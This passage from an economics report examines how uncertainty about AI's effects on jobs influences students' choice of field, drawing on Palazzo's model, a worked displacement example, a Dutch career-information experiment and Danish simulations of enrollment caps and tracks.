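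Much of the recovery came as graduates moved into well-paid work outside IT, so a badly timed choice of field need not ruin a career. AI could make such moves harder, however, because it affects many office occupations at once, whereas the dot-com crash mainly hit one industry.

### When uncertainty keeps people away

A student may accept that a field will probably pay well and still avoid it because nobody can be sure. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a model of this choice for the United States. People train when they are young and work when they are older. They choose among 14 paths, including technical manual jobs, medicine, law and no particular training, and each path has an expected effect of AI on demand and a degree of uncertainty about that effect. They value a path roughly as

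value = expected log pay − (ρ ÷ 2) × variance of log pay

and then subtract the cost of training, which includes how much they dislike the subject. The number ρ measures aversion to risk, and Palazzo sets it at 2. If pay in a path could easily turn out 30 percent above or below the forecast (one standard deviation), the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so people treat the path as if it paid about 9 percent less.

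Architecture is the most uncertain path in the model. Its employment falls by 4 percent in the main scenario, even though AI is expected to raise the demand for architects, and by 7 percent if people require more compensation for risk. A workforce of 100,000 would shrink to 96,000 in the first case and 93,000 in the second. Those who stay can expect higher pay because they are scarcer.

Crowding has the reverse effect in safer paths. With Palazzo's settings, a 10 percent increase in demand raises expected pay in a small path by only 10 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 7.8 percent, because competition from newcomers offsets the rest of the gain. AI raises or lowers expected pay by no more than 6 percent in any of the 14 paths. A student who switches to a safe field expecting a large rise in pay may therefore be disappointed.

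The 7 percent depends heavily on assumptions. Palazzo assumed that the compensation people demand for risk averages 5, 10 or 15 percent of pay, and the 7 percent comes from the highest setting. The model measures expected demand by the change in official ten-year job projections between 2021 and 2024, and uncertainty by the gap between the share of tasks AI could do and the share people already use it for. By that measure, an occupation in which people already use AI for every task it can do would have no uncertainty, although its workers might have good reason to worry. In the model, people also never switch after their first choice and always find work, while many students fear that they won't find a first job.

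Avoiding an uncertain field may be the right choice for an individual, such as someone with debts who prefers a modest but reliable income. The loss falls on the economy as a whole, which could have averaged the good outcomes against the bad ones across many people.

### How likely displacement must be to justify a safer field

A worked example shows when fear of AI should change a choice. Suppose one field pays $80,000 a year, or $45,000 if AI displaces the graduate from it, and another pays a certain $58,000. If p is the chance of displacement, the first field is better on average as long as

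80,000 − 35,000 × p > 58,000

which means p must be below 22 ÷ 35, or about 63 percent. Changing one assumption at a time moves this threshold a long way:

| Assumption | First field is better while the chance of displacement is below |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 63% |
| Mild aversion to risk | 56% |
| Stronger aversion to risk, as in Palazzo's model | 42% |
| Displaced graduates earn only $35,000 | 49% |
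| Displaced graduates can retrain and earn $53,000 after costs | 81% |
| Displacement comes after 10 years of a 40-year career | 84% |
| Crowding lowers pay in the safe field to $54,000 | 74% |

The figure of 42 percent uses a relative risk aversion of 3, equivalent to Palazzo's ρ of 2. With that degree of caution, the value of an income is proportional to −1 ÷ income², so a fall to $45,000 hurts much more than a rise to $80,000 helps. The two fields are then equally good when

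(1 − p) ÷ 80² + p ÷ 45² = 1 ÷ 58²

Being able to switch fields matters about as much as attitude to risk. Graduates whose skills are useless elsewhere should leave the first field if the risk of displacement reaches 49 percent, while those who can retrain at moderate cost can accept a risk of up to 81 percent. The timing of displacement matters about as much. Judged on average pay alone, the first field would still be at least as good a choice if displacement were certain but came after 15 years or more.

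Workers in Hartley and colleagues' study estimated a 20 percent risk of displacement on average. If graduates faced that risk in every two-year period for the first decade of a 40-year career, and none after that, about 67 percent would be displaced at some point. The first field would still pay about $59,500 a year on average, slightly more than the safe one.

In this example, overestimating the risk of displacement can cost a student more than underestimating it. If the true chance of displacement is 30 percent, the first field pays $69,500 on average, and a student who avoids it gives up $11,500 a year. If the true chance is 80 percent, the first field pays $52,000, and a student who enters it loses $6,000 a year. With different salaries, underestimating the risk could cost more. Students can't yet learn from any forecast whether the chance is 40 or 70 percent, so the most useful measures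 may be those that reduce the cost of a wrong choice.

### What better information achieves

The best evidence on giving students job-market information comes from a Dutch experiment by de Koning and colleagues with 28,186 students aged 13 to 16 at 243 schools. The students were on the pre-vocational track and used a career program that many schools already had. After a test of interests and abilities, the program listed 20 suitable occupations out of 353. Students picked their five favorites and guessed the job opportunities and hourly pay in each. Students at randomly chosen schools then saw a six-year forecast of job opportunities in those five occupations, in some cases with typical pay.

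Students had overestimated both, especially for the occupations they liked best. The information made their beliefs more accurate, although they spent only about three seconds on each item. During the session, 5.7 percent of the comparison group changed their favorite occupation, compared with up to 7.9 percent of the students who received the information.

School records for 9,305 of the students show that the effect lasted. Informed students entered vocational programs with job opportunities up to 2.4 percent better and typical pay up to 1.4 percent higher. Job opportunities were rated on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good", so the 2.4 percent is a small difference in rating, not a 2.4 percent higher chance of finding work. The pay gain was about €0.19 to €0.24 an hour, or €300 to €400 a year for someone who works 1,600 hours. Among students who had graduated, the advantage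 in job opportunities was about 3 percent, but the difference in pay was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The intervention cost €2.13 per informed student.

These are the prospects of the occupations the students trained for, and the researchers have not yet reported what the students earn. A programming error also forced them to drop many students from the long-term results. The dropped students were those whose five favorites all had mediocre or poor prospects, so they may have needed the information most.

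The experiment worked better than many earlier ones, possibly because it dealt with occupations. In most studies, telling students what graduates of a whole field earn had little or no effect. In one study cited by de Koning and colleagues, students became more likely to enroll in whatever field they had read about, regardless of what they read. The Dutch students mostly stayed within the sectors they already liked and chose more promising occupations there. Advice about AI could take the same approach. A student who likes working with numbers may find a comparison of auditing, insurance and data analysis more useful than a warning that business is exposed to AI.

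The effect was clearest for students in their second-to-last year of school, who were close enough to the decision to pay attention but still had time to act. The forecasts also took into account how many other people would be looking for the same jobs, which reduces the risk of sending everyone into one occupation. But forecasting six years ahead was easier in 2017 than it is now. Honest forecasters would have to give a wide range of outcomes for AI, and nobody has shown that students respond sensibly to a range.

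### Later choices, broader skills and easier switching

Students who specialize later can use more recent information. In the example above, suppose the chance of displacement is 50 percent. A student who commits to the first field now can expect $62,500 a year. A student who could first find out whether AI will displace that field's graduates could expect $69,000, the average of $80,000 and $58,000. Even after giving up one of 40 working years to wait, that student would average about $67,300.

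A single year will rarely resolve that much uncertainty. If the student gets only a hint that is right 70 percent of the time, waiting leads to an average of about $62,200, slightly less than choosing immediately. Taking a year off is therefore a poor general strategy. Delaying the choice while enrolled in a degree is more attractive, because the student keeps earning credits.

The closest evidence on later specialization comes from the Danish simulations. Danish students choose a track in upper secondary school that limits which degrees they can enter, and popular degrees also cap enrollment. Smeets and colleagues found that removing only the caps would raise GDP by 0.3 percent, while removing both the caps and the tracks would raise it by 1.3 percent, even without a shock from AI. Early decisions therefore seem to limit many students' later options. However, the simulation leaves out the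 cost of extra places and assumes that everyone who enters a degree completes it, including students who did not take the advanced mathematics it requires.

Broader skills make it easier to change occupations after graduation. When pay in their occupation falls by 1 percent, Danish graduates in general fields such as business administration are about six times as likely to leave it as graduates in specialized fields such as health care. The disadvantage is a weaker fit with any one job. *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Barany and Holzheu, 2023) compares a sprinter, who should win the short race, with a decathlete, who would do better in most other events. Graduates of specialized majors also earn more early in their careers. Students who choose a general field therefore give up some early pay for protection against a decline in one occupation, and those who are fairly sure that an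 occupation will last have less reason to do so.

Colleges can make it easier to switch programs by accepting more credits from other programs and adding places where demand is high. Help for people who already have jobs may matter even more. After the dot-com crash, experienced Swedish IT workers mostly stayed in the industry and moved to firms that paid less, and Liu estimates that their earnings fell by about 15 percent relative to those of other graduates. Retraining could in principle give such workers a better option, but US programs have a weak record.

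Governments might instead steer students by subsidizing, for example, trades or AI degrees. Ryoo and Rosen advise against paying for technical training ahead of demand unless policymakers know more about the future job market than students do, which is probably not the case with AI. Subsidizing one occupation could also draw too many students into it, making a seemingly safe choice disappointing, whereas transferable credits are useful whichever occupations grow.

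### Who bears the cost of mistakes

In the Danish simulation of AI, people who would have had low incomes anyway lose the most under the current rules, while those with middle and high incomes tend to gain more. This is partly because enrollment caps reserve popular degrees for students with high grades, who also tend to have the highest earning potential. A student with low grades may see that a field is declining but be unable to enter a better one. Without caps and tracks, graduates with low initial incomes gain the most, and more of the losses fall on those with the highest initial incomes.

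Students from poorer areas may also start with worse information. In the Dutch experiment, students from better-off neighborhoods estimated pay more accurately, perhaps because their parents knew more, although they chose occupations that paid slightly less. The information improved choices in both kinds of neighborhood.

Boys in the experiment overestimated pay and job opportunities more than girls did, but girls chose occupations with worse prospects for both. After seeing the information, girls tended to move toward occupations with better job opportunities and boys toward better-paid ones, though this difference could be due to chance. In the United States, more men than women told Gallup that they had already changed field because of AI, so men will be affected more whether those changes turn out to be mistakes or useful early adjustments.

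Family money also affects how much risk a student can take. In the worked example, a student whose parents could help after a setback might choose by average pay and accept up to a 63 percent chance of displacement. A student who would struggle on $45,000 might reasonably accept no more than 42 percent. If both believe the chance is 50 percent, the first chooses the risky field and the second chooses the safe one. The poorer student hasn't misjudged AI but still gives up an average of $4,500 a year.
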